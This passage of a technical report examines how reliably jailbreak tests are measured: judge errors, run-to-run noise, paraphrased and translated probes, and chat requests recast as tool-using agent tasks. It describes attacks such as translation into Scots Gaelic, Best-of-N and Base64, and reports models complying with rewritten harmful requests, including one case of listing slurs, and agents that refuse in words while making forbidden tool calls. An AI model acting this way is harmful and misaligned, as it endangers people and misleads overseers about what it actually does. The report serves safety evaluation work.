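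Testing each version only once is also unreliable. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the verdict on a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict on 20 responses for 92.5% of prompts. This implies that two runs of the same prompt would disagree roughly 8% to 14% of the time. A tester who ran each version once would see apparent changes at about that rate even if the rewrite had no effect.

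### When the judge makes different mistakes on each version

Let α (alpha) be the true share of responses that are unsafe. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of unsafe responses that it labels unsafe, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of safe responses that it wrongly labels unsafe. With one response per request, the ASR includes the unsafe responses that the judge catches and the safe ones that it gets wrong, so its expected value is:

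E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two models and note that the same problem arises when comparing attacks. This report applies their example to two versions of a probe.

| Version | True rate (α) | TPR | FPR | Judge accuracy | Expected ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| Rewrite | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

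The measured ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46 for the original and 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 for the rewrite. It differs by 14 percentage points even though the model is equally safe on both versions and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The difference arises because the judge misses more unsafe responses to the original and raises more false alarms on the rewrite. A test for differential item functioning would detect it as a difference between the versions. On the ETS scale it comes to about −1.33, which would put the rewrite in class B given enough data.

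False positives matter most when the model is safe. If the true rate were 2% on both versions, the same judge would give expected ASRs of 17% and 31%, and nearly all the "successes" would be mistakes. Repeated tries make this worse. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe responses, with independent errors, would count an attack that never works as successful on 39.5% of requests after 50 tries each.

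If we know the judge's error rates, we can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This gives 0.5 for both versions in the table. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) both describe this correction and estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of human-labelled responses. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because TPR − FPR is then close to zero. It also notes that using one labelled sample for several models assumes the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

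Rewriting a probe can easily break that assumption. If a tester corrected the rewrite's ASR of 0.60 with the error rates from the original, the result would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or about 0.73, which is further from the true rate of 0.5 than the uncorrected 0.60. The tester needs a labelled sample of responses to each version.

### The Scots Gaelic jailbreak

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach reported that translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded 43% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4. They illustrated this with the opening of a response to a request about explosives, in which GPT-4 appeared to start giving instructions.

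Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the result in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) describe the attempt in a post, *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*. GPT-4's response to the same prompt began much like the published one, so they first thought they had succeeded. GPT-4 had not refused, but when they read the rest of its response, they found generic advice about planning, gathering materials and testing, with almost nothing that would help someone build a bomb.

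Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 responses for harmfulness and compared the ratings with those of automated judges. The simplest judge, string matching, counts a response as a success unless it contains a typical refusal phrase. Its scores averaged 0.484 higher than the human ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. The team's own judge, StrongREJECT, gives zero for a refusal and otherwise scores how specific and convincing the response is. Its scores averaged 0.012 higher than the human ratings.

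"A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks" tested the hypothesis that many attacks make models less capable as well as more willing to answer. To separate the two effects, it tried 37 attacks on Dolphin, a model without safety training that rarely refuses. The attacks best at preventing refusals in other models tended to make Dolphin's answers worse. The paper also applied the attacks to harmless multiple-choice questions. GPT-4o normally answered 75% correctly, but fewer than 15% when the questions were encoded in Base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. Testers can run the same check on any rewrite.

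Nguyen and colleagues' results show that the choice of judge can still reverse the apparent effect of translation. They translated 50 requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, and tested Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B. Combining the three models gives these ASRs:

| Judge | Unmodified requests | Translated requests |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | 12.7% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 1.3% | 62.7% |
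| Qwen3 30B with StrongREJECT's instructions | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Under the first two judges, translation looks like a powerful attack. Under the third, it looks slightly less effective than asking in English, even though each translated request had four tries, one per language, and each unmodified request had one. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's 50 selected responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. The 96% is clearly misleading, but the small fall under the third judge may not be real. That judge's figures come from only 12 and 4 successes out of 150, and Nguyen and colleagues did not check it against human labels.

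The figure may be low because these models don't understand Scots Gaelic well enough to help, rather than because their safety training works in that language. The result may therefore not hold for more capable models.

### How accurate judges are on responses to attacks

Developers usually check a judge against human labels before releasing it, but attacks can change the kind of response it has to assess. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests four published judges on four open-weight models' responses to several attacks. The 100 underlying requests came from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful behaviours. People labelled 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 to 5, with 3 or more counting as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were often close to chance. HarmBench's own judge was right 45% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified requests,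 and 58% on a larger Gemma model's.

The errors could change which attack looked best. On the smallest model, Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR. This attack makes random changes to the characters in a prompt and can try up to 10,000 times. After the team multiplied each ASR by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful, Best-of-N had the lowest corrected ASR. This correction may go too far because it ignores unsafe responses that the judge missed, and because a request with many flagged responses is more likely to have at least one real success than a request with a single flagged response.

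These accuracy figures also describe only difficult cases. To save effort, the team asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and people rated 78% of those as harmless. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Agreement was much higher in *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), where three language models matched two experts' labels 89% to 97% of the time on a random sample of 700 responses to attacks. The difference in sampling probably explains much of the gap. But when a model rarely gives unsafe responses, even a few errors on difficult cases can make up most of the ASR.

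Huang and colleagues reviewed 37 studies of jailbreaks (attacks that get around a model's safety training) and built a judge called GuidedEval, which uses a separate checklist for each request to look for specific information an attacker would need. Some attacks had reported attack success rates (ASRs) above 90%, but the best one scored only about 30% on the new benchmark. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because GuidedEval gives partial credit for each item on the checklist, while most earlier ASRs counted whole successes.

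Their breakdown of false positives is more useful for comparing two versions of a probe. They collected several types of failed responses and measured how often each judge counted each type as a success.

| Type of failed response | String matching | StrongREJECT | GuidedEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees to help, then declines | 8% | 22% | 6% |
| Gives only general advice | 36% | 25% | 9% |
| Restates the request without answering | 88% | 17% | 5% |
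| Misunderstands the request | 73% | 39% | 7% |

Suppose a model agrees and then declines when asked in English, but restates the request when asked in another language. String matching would give an ASR of about 8% for the first version and 88% for the second, although neither version worked. Even StrongREJECT scores misunderstandings much higher than restatements, and Huang and colleagues say that translation often causes misunderstandings. The rates are approximate because a language model sorted the responses into these types, and a few responses contained some harmful information.

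Judges also miss harmful content. Huang and colleagues found that safety warnings, an educational tone, and the irrelevant detail in responses to fictional scenarios all led earlier judges to do this. A rewrite that presents a request as a lesson or a story could therefore elicit more harmful content while its measured ASR falls.

Using several judges does not reliably solve the problem. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, judges were sometimes almost unanimous and still wrong, and one judge was right on only 17% of the responses that all the others had misjudged. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) argue that fully rewording a judge's instructions effectively creates a new measuring instrument, which needs its own reliability check. By the same reasoning, translating the judge's instructions along with the probe changes the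 scoring method as well as the test.

### Does better scoring remove the effect of wording?

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to wording comes from rigid scoring. They tested seven models on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and reading, using 12 versions of the instructions for each. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the conventional method checks which answer option the model assigns the highest probability. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 0.28. When a language model judged the written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005. The average correlation between model rankings under different instructions also rose, from 0.30 to 0.92 for the four open-weight models.

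This is good reason to distrust a large effect of wording when the scoring is rigid, as with string matching for refusals. But none of the six benchmarks was about safety, and Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer to every question, so it only had to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. A safety judge usually has no answer key and must decide whether a response is harmful, so its verdict could depend more on style. GuidedEval's checklists, the closest equivalent to an answer key, reduced the variance between scores from different judge models by at least 76%, which suggests that something like an answer key helps. However, someone has to write a checklist for each request, and judges that agree on a score can still all be wrong.

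The rewriting was also milder. Hua and colleagues changed the instructions and answer format but not the questions, whereas people who rewrite attack prompts often change the harmful request itself.

Their human labels also show that stable averages can hide changes on individual questions. For each benchmark, people marked one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 versions of the instructions. Only 73% of the questions got the same verdict every time, and the figure fell to 52% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The models gave their most probable answer each time, so random sampling doesn't explain the changes. Changes that cancel out in an average score still matter to a red-teamer who wants to replace one leaked probe with one rewrite.

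## Experiments with paraphrased and translated requests

An average can stay the same while results on individual requests change, so a tester comparing two versions of a probe has to pair the results by request. In the simplest design, the tester sends both versions of each request to the same model, scores the responses with one judge, and counts the requests whose outcome changed. Zhou and colleagues ran one of the more carefully controlled experiments of this kind.

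### Five versions of 370 requests

The 370 harmful requests came from AdvBench and HarmBench and covered physical harm, cyber abuse, fraud and violent crime. Zhou and colleagues prepared four rewrites of each request in advance: a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a sentence mixing Chinese and English, and an indirect question. They then sent the originals and rewrites, with identical wording, to five models. Some earlier experimenters asked the tested model to translate or reword a request before answering it, so a bad result could reflect poor rewriting as well as poor safety.

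Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every response, with the original harmful request for reference. None of the tested models came from Anthropic, its developer. To check the judge, one person labelled 185 responses without seeing its verdicts. Their agreement on which responses were unsafe, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.86 overall, 0.92 on English responses, 0.82 on Chinese ones and 0.81 on responses to mixed sentences. Zhou and colleagues consider this stable. But kappa does not separate false alarms from missed unsafe responses, so the judge could still raise more false alarms in one language than in another, and 55 responses each in the Chinese and mixed groups are too few to rule that out.

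The judge checked harmful intent separately and approved 92% to 94% of the paraphrases, translations and mixed sentences, but only 82% of the indirect questions, some of which had softened into abstract queries.

The table gives the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe response.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Chinese | Mixed | Indirect question | Average of the five | Unsafe in at least one |
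|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6 | 7.3 | 13.5 | 7.3 | 8.4 | 8.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 13.2 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 10.8 | 13.9 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 14.3 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 13.8 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 6.8 | 15.7 | 25.1 |

No single rewrite was the most dangerous for all five models. Fewer refusals also didn't always mean more unsafe responses. Averaged over the five models, the refusal rate fell from 82% for the original requests to 75% for the Chinese translations, while the unsafe rate stayed at about 12%.

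Gemini 2.5 Pro shows this most clearly. It gave unsafe responses to the Chinese requests about half as often as to the originals, even though it refused fewer of them (59% against 71%). Assuming that no response counted as both a refusal and unsafe, about a third of its Chinese responses were neither, compared with 14% in English. One possible cause is the 256-token limit on every response (tokens are short pieces of text). Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this limit may cut off a long answer before it reaches any harmful detail. If that happened more often in Chinese, part of the apparent improvement is method bias.

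### McNemar's test on the one significant increase

Zhou and colleagues compared each rewrite with the original for each model, making 20 comparisons. Six differences were statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Five were decreases in unsafe responses, including DeepSeek-V3's on indirect questions and Gemini 2.5 Pro's on mixed sentences. The sixth was an increase in GPT-4o-mini's unsafe responses in Chinese, from 7.6% to 13.5%.

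Zhou and colleagues give two of the four counts that break down the increase, 24 and 2. The other two can be calculated from the unsafe rates.

| | Safe in Chinese | Unsafe in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in the original | 318 | 24 |
| Unsafe in the original | 2 | 26 |

McNemar's test ignores the 344 requests with the same outcome in both versions. If translation made no difference, each of the 26 switches would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of two or fewer going one particular way is:

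(1 + 26 + 325) / 2^26 = 352 / 67,108,864 ≈ 0.000005

The three numbers in the brackets are the numbers of ways to get zero, one and two such switches out of 26. The imbalance could have gone in either direction, so the p-value is twice the result, or about 0.00001.

With 20 tests, about one would fall below p = 0.05 by chance even if no rewrite had any effect. The Holm correction accounts for this by multiplying the smallest p-value by 20, the next smallest by 19, and so on. Even multiplied by 20, this p-value is 0.0002. The estimated increase is 22 requests, or 5.9 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 3 to 9 points.

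The 14 nonsignificant comparisons are much weaker evidence that the versions are equivalent. The median comparison had 26 switches, which would have to split at least 21 to 5 to be significant after correction. That is a net change of 16 requests, or 4.3 points, so the experiment would often miss a smaller effect. One comparison had only six switches. Even if all six had gone the same way, p would have been 0.03 before correction, too high to be significant after it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the tests lack power. To show equivalence, a tester would need to decide in advance what difference is small enough to ignore, then check that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin.

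McNemar's test also can't detect changes that cancel out. If 30 requests became unsafe in the rewrite and another 30 became safe, p would be 1, even though the two versions' results differed on 60 requests.

### Does a single wording underestimate the risk?

Zhou and colleagues found that between 12% and 28% of requests drew an unsafe response at least once across five versions of each request, which is 1.3 to 2.3 times the rate for the original alone (first table, last column).

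Some increase was almost guaranteed, because a request that is unsafe in the original also counts as unsafe in the combined figure, which therefore can't be lower than the original's. Zhou and colleagues recognise this and also compare the combined figure with the worst single version for each model. It is 3.3 to 12.9 points higher, and the confidence intervals exclude zero for all five models. But this difference can't be negative either, so an interval that excludes zero is weak evidence. The size of the difference is more informative. On average, testing one version found 53% of the requests that failed in any of the five versions, and testing three found 85%. A different set of rewrites could give quite different percentages.

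The conclusion changes if we measure how often a typical version draws an unsafe response. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the unsafe response rate averages about 10% over the five versions, compared with 14.9% for the original, so the original overestimates the typical risk. It also overestimates the risk for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but slightly underestimates it for the two OpenAI models.

Both measures are useful. An attacker who keeps rewording a request until something works cares whether any version succeeds, but the share of requests for which one does depends on how many versions the tester tries, just as it does with repeated tries of one prompt. A developer who wants to know how often ordinary users receive harmful answers needs an average weighted by how often people use each phrasing. An unweighted average of five laboratory versions only roughly approximates this.

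Neither measure shows whether one version can replace another. For GPT-4o-mini, 26 of the 28 requests that failed in English also failed in Chinese, so the translated set would have caught nearly all the English failures. But 24 of the 50 Chinese failures had not appeared in English. A developer who fixed the 28 English failures and retested only in English could miss those 24.

### The noise floor

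A rewrite only matters if it changes more outcomes than rerunning the original prompt does. Zhou and colleagues measured this *noise floor* by sending each original request to GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 five times at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token. Although 98% of DeepSeek-V3's repeated responses differed in wording, the safety verdict never changed, so the noise floor was 0 in 370, with an upper confidence limit of 1.0%. For the same two models, 9.2% and 6.2% of requests got a safe response in their original form but an unsafe response to at least one rewrite, so randomness between runs is unlikely to explain these changes.

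No noise floor was measured for the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest share of newly unsafe requests, at 13.0%.

Other researchers have found much higher noise floors. For *The Instability of Safety*, Erik Larsen ran 876 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench with five random seeds (numbers that start the random number generator) at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table gives the percentage of requests whose label changed at least once across the five seeds.

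| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1 | 23.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2 | 22.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0 | 18.4 |

At temperature 0 the random seed shouldn't matter, but the hardware still introduces small differences. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the result depends on the order of the additions, which can vary with the other requests the system is processing at the same time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, describe how this can change a single token and, through it, the rest of the response. In their reruns at temperature 0, only 12% to 58% of responses were identical, and 1.0% to 4.3% of refusal verdicts changed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) adds that these hardware effects are largest for tokens with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible near 0 or 1. We therefore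 expect most of the noise to come from requests that the model could plausibly either refuse or answer.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, the changed verdicts nearly cancelled out in the totals. An overall attack success rate can therefore be reproducible even when the results for individual probes aren't, which is a problem for a tester who wants to replace just one.

The judge adds its own noise. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses with all five seeds for 154 of Larsen's requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened for only one of 643 such requests. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1. Setting a judge's temperature to 0 reduces this noise but doesn't eliminate it. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that the verdicts of two OpenAI models still changed 2.8% and 7.9% of the time at temperature 0.

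Differences in design probably explain much of the gap between Larsen's noise floor and the zero that Zhou and colleagues found. Larsen used three labels, and many of the changes were between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 combinations of seed and temperature, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label. With two labels, this fell to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as unsafe and 11.4% if it counted as safe. The topics also differed, since Zhou and colleagues' four categories don't include copyright. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable in Larsen's data. Only 11% of them got the same label in at least 16 of 20 runs, compared with all 15 self-harm requests. Larsen's models were also smaller than most of those Zhou and colleagues tested.

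Testers therefore have to measure the noise floor with their own model, judge, topics and temperature, rather than rely on a figure from someone else's experiment. They should preferably measure it on the rewrites as well as the originals, because the model's responses to a rewrite may vary more between runs. Temperature matters most. In Larsen's data for Llama 3.1 8B, a single run gave the same label as the majority of five runs for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0, but for only 90.3% at temperature 1. Zhou and colleagues tested only temperature 0, so some of the differences they found between versions could be hard to tell from noise at the higher temperatures that many products use.

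### Was it the language or the translation?

Zhou and colleagues used Google Translate to produce three of their four rewrites, including the paraphrases. A quirk of that software could affect several versions, so the four rewrites are less independent than they look. The indirect questions provide a partial check because a language model wrote them, so the translation software can't have caused any unsafe responses to them. Used alone, they produced new unsafe responses for 1.1% to 4.6% of requests in the three models with reported figures.

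A more direct control is to translate the requests again with a different tool and check whether the result holds. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes this comparison and uses two other models to check whether each translation preserved the requested action, its target and its constraints. These models approved between 86.5% and 100% of the translated requests. Zhang and colleagues' analysis of language differences across 61 model configurations is somewhat reassuring, because translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how individual prompts shifted between languages.

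The small effects that Zhou and colleagues found for Chinese shouldn't be generalised to other languages or models. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), translated prompts drew unsafe responses from four openly available models 2.4 to 4.4 times as often as the English originals. The largest ratio in Zhou and colleagues' data is 1.8, for GPT-4o-mini. Chinese is also well represented in training data, unlike many of the languages in which safety training seems to be weakest.

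Tests in less common languages are harder to check. In a small experiment with HarmBench requests, *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports 35 unsafe responses to 375 machine-translated prompts in five languages, and none to 75 English prompts. One of the highest rates, 24% for a group of Yoruba prompts, comes from six responses that no Yoruba speaker has verified. Weak safety training, poor translation, or mistakes by the automated judge could explain the difference.

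Rewriting may also make models less consistent in general without making them less safe. Zhou and colleagues tested this by rewriting 250 harmless prompts in the same way, using XSTest, a set of safe requests that superficially resemble dangerous ones. Depending on the model, models answered 6% to 18% of these prompts in their original form but refused at least one rewrite. This rate is similar to the 5% to 13% of harmful requests whose responses became unsafe after rewriting, and it is much higher for Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.

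The comparison is only suggestive because the harmless prompts cover different topics from the harmful ones and may be closer to the borderline. *How I Aligned Your Model* controls for this better by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless counterpart, as ROK-FORTRESS does.

### When people check the apparent failures

In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models behave as their developers' published safety documents claim. They started with 97 prompts from SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that models are supposed to refuse. They then used software to make 1,836 rewrites through small edits, such as replacing a word with a near-synonym, removing an adjective, changing "I" to "a person", or swapping one ethnic or religious group for another.

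Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 each refused more than 95% of the original prompts. Three automated judges then voted on the responses to the rewrites and found 312 cases in which a model had refused the original but complied with the rewrite. Three researchers read all 312 and confirmed only 19. In 159 cases the rewrite had lost the harmful intent, and in 94 others the model hadn't really complied. The researchers could not settle most of the rest.

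This happened even though most of the rewrites kept the original's harmful intent. In a sample of 150, people judged that 89% had kept it, but among the 312 apparent failures, only 28% had. The share was lower there because a model is much more likely to answer a rewrite that has accidentally become harmless. Testers therefore need to check the apparent failures separately, even when the average score for intent preservation is good.

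Zhou and colleagues' results seem less vulnerable to softened rewrites. Their judge compared each response with the original harmful request, so a harmless answer to a softened question shouldn't have counted as unsafe, whereas Moshood and colleagues' automated judges only decided whether the model had refused or complied. Excluding the rewrites that had lost their intent also barely changed Zhou and colleagues' main figures, although the same model judged both intent and safety and could have made the same mistake twice.

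The 19 confirmed cases came from 11 of the 167 combinations of model and prompt that Moshood and colleagues could test, or 6.6%. That rate is near the bottom of Zhou and colleagues' range of 5% to 13%, even though Moshood and colleagues tried around 20 rewrites per prompt instead of four. The newer models may be more consistent, but the milder edits and higher standard of proof could also explain the low rate.

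Moshood and colleagues also ran each of the 312 apparently successful rewrites four more times, and the models complied in about 80% of those runs. Some decline was likely, since they selected these rewrites for having succeeded once. A tester would have to rerun the originals equally often to estimate the difference between an original and its rewrite, because a model that refused once might comply on another try.

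One confirmed case shows how hard it can be to decide whether a rewrite is still the same probe. The original prompt asked for the most offensive slurs to use against one racial group, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused. The rewrite asked what slurs would be used against a different group. The model listed them in all five runs and suggested that the list could be useful for education or content moderation. The rewrite changed the apparent purpose as well as the group, since someone who expects to hear such words might ask the second question. The response may still be a failure, but it isn't clear that the original tested for the same failure.

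### Paraphrase checks that found little change

Some benchmark developers reword their prompts to check that their scores don't depend on the exact text. In *MANAGERBENCH*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2025) had models act as a manager choosing between an option that meets a business goal but harms people and a safe option that misses the goal. They then had GPT-4o paraphrase the goal statement and tested one model from each of four families. With the new wording, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the safe option about 5 percentage points more often, while the other three models changed by 0.2 points or less. In a parallel set of scenarios where only objects such as furniture were at risk, no model changed by more than about 1 point.

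Simhi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark is robust to superficial changes in wording. Changes in meaning did affect the scores. When they added an instruction stressing the importance of the goal, some models' safety scores fell by more than 10 points. However, the paraphrase changed only a small part of a long prompt and left the scenario and both options intact. The results are also averages, so models could have changed their choices in individual scenarios without affecting the scores if changes in opposite directions cancelled out.

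Zhou and colleagues paraphrased whole requests in English, with a similarly small effect on the averages. The unsafe rate rose by at most 1.6 points and fell by at most 5.1. Together, these results suggest that careful paraphrasing within one language usually has little effect on a model's overall score, which is useful for a developer who wants to replace a whole set of leaked probes.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) applies the same kind of check more thoroughly. A language model reworded each entire prompt under strict instructions to preserve the facts and the order of the options, and 262 of 285 rewrites passed a review. The paper reports a confidence interval for each change, which shows how large an effect the check could have missed. It also notes that a stable score on these rewrites doesn't show that other rewording would have no effect.

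### Why a changed response may not mean a different weakness

These experiments can all show that a model responds differently to two versions of a request, but it is much harder to infer from that difference that the versions test different weaknesses.

Suppose a model always responds safely to 80% of requests. For each of the other 20%, every new wording has a 25% chance of drawing an unsafe response, whichever version it belongs to. Each version then has an expected ASR of 5%, and the versions are equivalent in the statistical sense. With an original and four rewrites, the share of requests that are safe in the original and unsafe in at least one rewrite would be:

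0.20 × 0.75 × (1 − 0.75^4) ≈ 0.10

That is 10% of all requests, well within Zhou and colleagues' range. The noise floor could still be zero, because at temperature 0 the model may give the same verdict every time it receives the same wording. Their result could therefore come from a single weakness and a group of borderline requests whose outcome depends on small details of the text, and repeating the original can't rule this out. A better baseline would be a set of trivial edits, such as an extra space or a different punctuation mark, which shouldn't change what the probe measures.

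On the same Chinese translations, GPT-4o-mini's unsafe rate rose by 5.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 7.1. If the translations were simply blunter or vaguer than the originals, we would expect all five models to move in the same direction, so the effect must depend at least partly on the model.

The models also ranked differently on the indirect questions. In the original wording, DeepSeek-V3 had the highest unsafe rate, 13.5 points above GPT-4o's, which was the lowest. On the indirect questions, DeepSeek-V3 had the second-lowest rate, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates shrank to 4.6 points. We would expect this if the indirect questions had lower discrimination, although five models are too few to estimate discrimination. Loss of intent probably explains only part of the change. If the 18% of indirect questions that lost their harmful intent were spread evenly over the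 requests, they would reduce each model's unsafe rate by about a fifth, but DeepSeek-V3's fell by nearly two thirds.

A similar fall in the ASR can come from different changes in models' responses. Indirect wording reduced the unsafe rate to about 7% for both DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeek-V3 refused more often (86% of requests, up from 77%), while Gemini 2.5 Pro refused less often and gave more harmless or useless answers. DeepSeek-V3 may have treated the indirect questions as more suspicious, and Gemini 2.5 Pro may have treated them as abstract questions and answered accordingly. The responses alone can't confirm either explanation, or show whether training that fixes a model's response to the original request would also fix its response to the rewrite.

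## Experiments that turn a chat request into a tool-using task

A paraphrased or translated request still asks the model for a written reply, but turning a chat request into an agent task changes the task as well as the words. Kumar, Lau and colleagues ran an early experiment with web browser agents in *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025). They compiled 100 harmful browser tasks, 54 of them adapted from chat benchmarks with as few changes as possible. For example, a request for an email persuading someone to reveal their social security number became an instruction to write that email to a particular address. OpenAI's GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests as a chatbot and 74% as a browser agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes similar increases for another web agent and for coding agents.

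### What changes when a chatbot becomes an agent

Retargeting usually changes at least four things at once, so the jump from 12% to 74% has no single obvious cause. The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant. The model receives a list of tools, with each tool's function and required inputs. The user tells the model to carry out the task instead of writing about it. The tester counts unsafe actions instead of unsafe sentences.

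The definition of failure matters because a model can refuse and act in the same response. In one example from *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to "quietly" fetch a patient's full record. The model wrote that it could not do so without a proper access request, but in the same response it called the records tool with the option for protected health information switched on. A judge that reads only the text would rate this response safe, while a program that checks only the tool calls would rate it unsafe.

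*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often models refuse a request in text but still attempt a forbidden tool call. The study gave six models imitation tools in six fields, including finance and law, and scored the text and the tool calls of each run separately. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused in the text of 266 runs but attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them, or 79%. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figure was 7%. Some of these runs may be less alarming than they sound, because only the final message counted as text, so a model that fetched the data and then declined to pass it on would be included. Cartagena and Teixeira still treat that as a failure, because in a real system the query would already have gone out.

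The models had tools in every run of this experiment, although several later papers, including Gupta and colleagues', describe it as a comparison between chat and tool versions of the same request. The 79% therefore shows that an agent's words can be a poor guide to its actions, but not whether a refusal in chat carries over to an agent.

### Refusal rates under five conditions

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) separates the system prompt, the visible tools and the instruction to act. Its requests come from *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 110 harmful tasks in 11 categories. One task is to find a forger online and email an order for a fake passport. Versions with fewer details, or with a hint about which tool to use first, bring the total to 440. The tools only imitate real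 ones. Each harmful task has a harmless counterpart, such as emailing a consulate about a lost passport. The benchmark scores how much of a task an agent completes and records refusals separately, so testers can tell whether an agent failed at the task or refused it.

Rodríguez and colleagues kept the text of each request unchanged and varied what surrounded it:

- **Chat:** an ordinary system prompt, no tools, and an instruction to answer in prose.
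- **Agent prompt:** a system prompt describing an autonomous assistant that should use its tools, but no actual tools, and the same instruction to answer in prose.
- **Tools, mild prompt:** the relevant tools and seven general ones, with a system prompt that mentions them but doesn't tell the model to call them. The model should still answer in prose.
- **Tools, full prompt:** the same tools and instruction, with the full agent prompt.
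- **Told to act:** the same tools and full agent prompt, but with an instruction to carry out the request by calling tools.

The researchers wrote three versions of each instruction and sampled eight responses to each at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused.

| Model | Chat | Agent prompt | Tools, mild prompt | Tools, full prompt | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
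| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 74.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 73.0 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 39.5 | 9.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 60.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 53.5 | 45.4 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 85.0 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 79.1 | 67.3 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 82.6 | 79.4 |

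Telling a model that it was an agent had little effect without tools. The change was statistically significant for only three models, and two of those refused more often. All eight models refused less often when they could see the tools, even though they were still instructed to write prose. With the full prompt, refusal rates were 8.5 to 54.5 percentage points below the chat rate. The instruction to act lowered them further, bringing the total drop to between 15.5 and 84.4 points.

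### Why model rankings matter more than the average drop

If the agent version were just a harder test of the same property (uniform DIF), a tester could correct for the difference, and the models should keep roughly the same order. Under the two-parameter model, a safer model is more likely to respond safely to any given probe with positive discrimination, however difficult the probe is. Two sets of such probes that depend on the same safety level must therefore rank the models identically, apart from noise.

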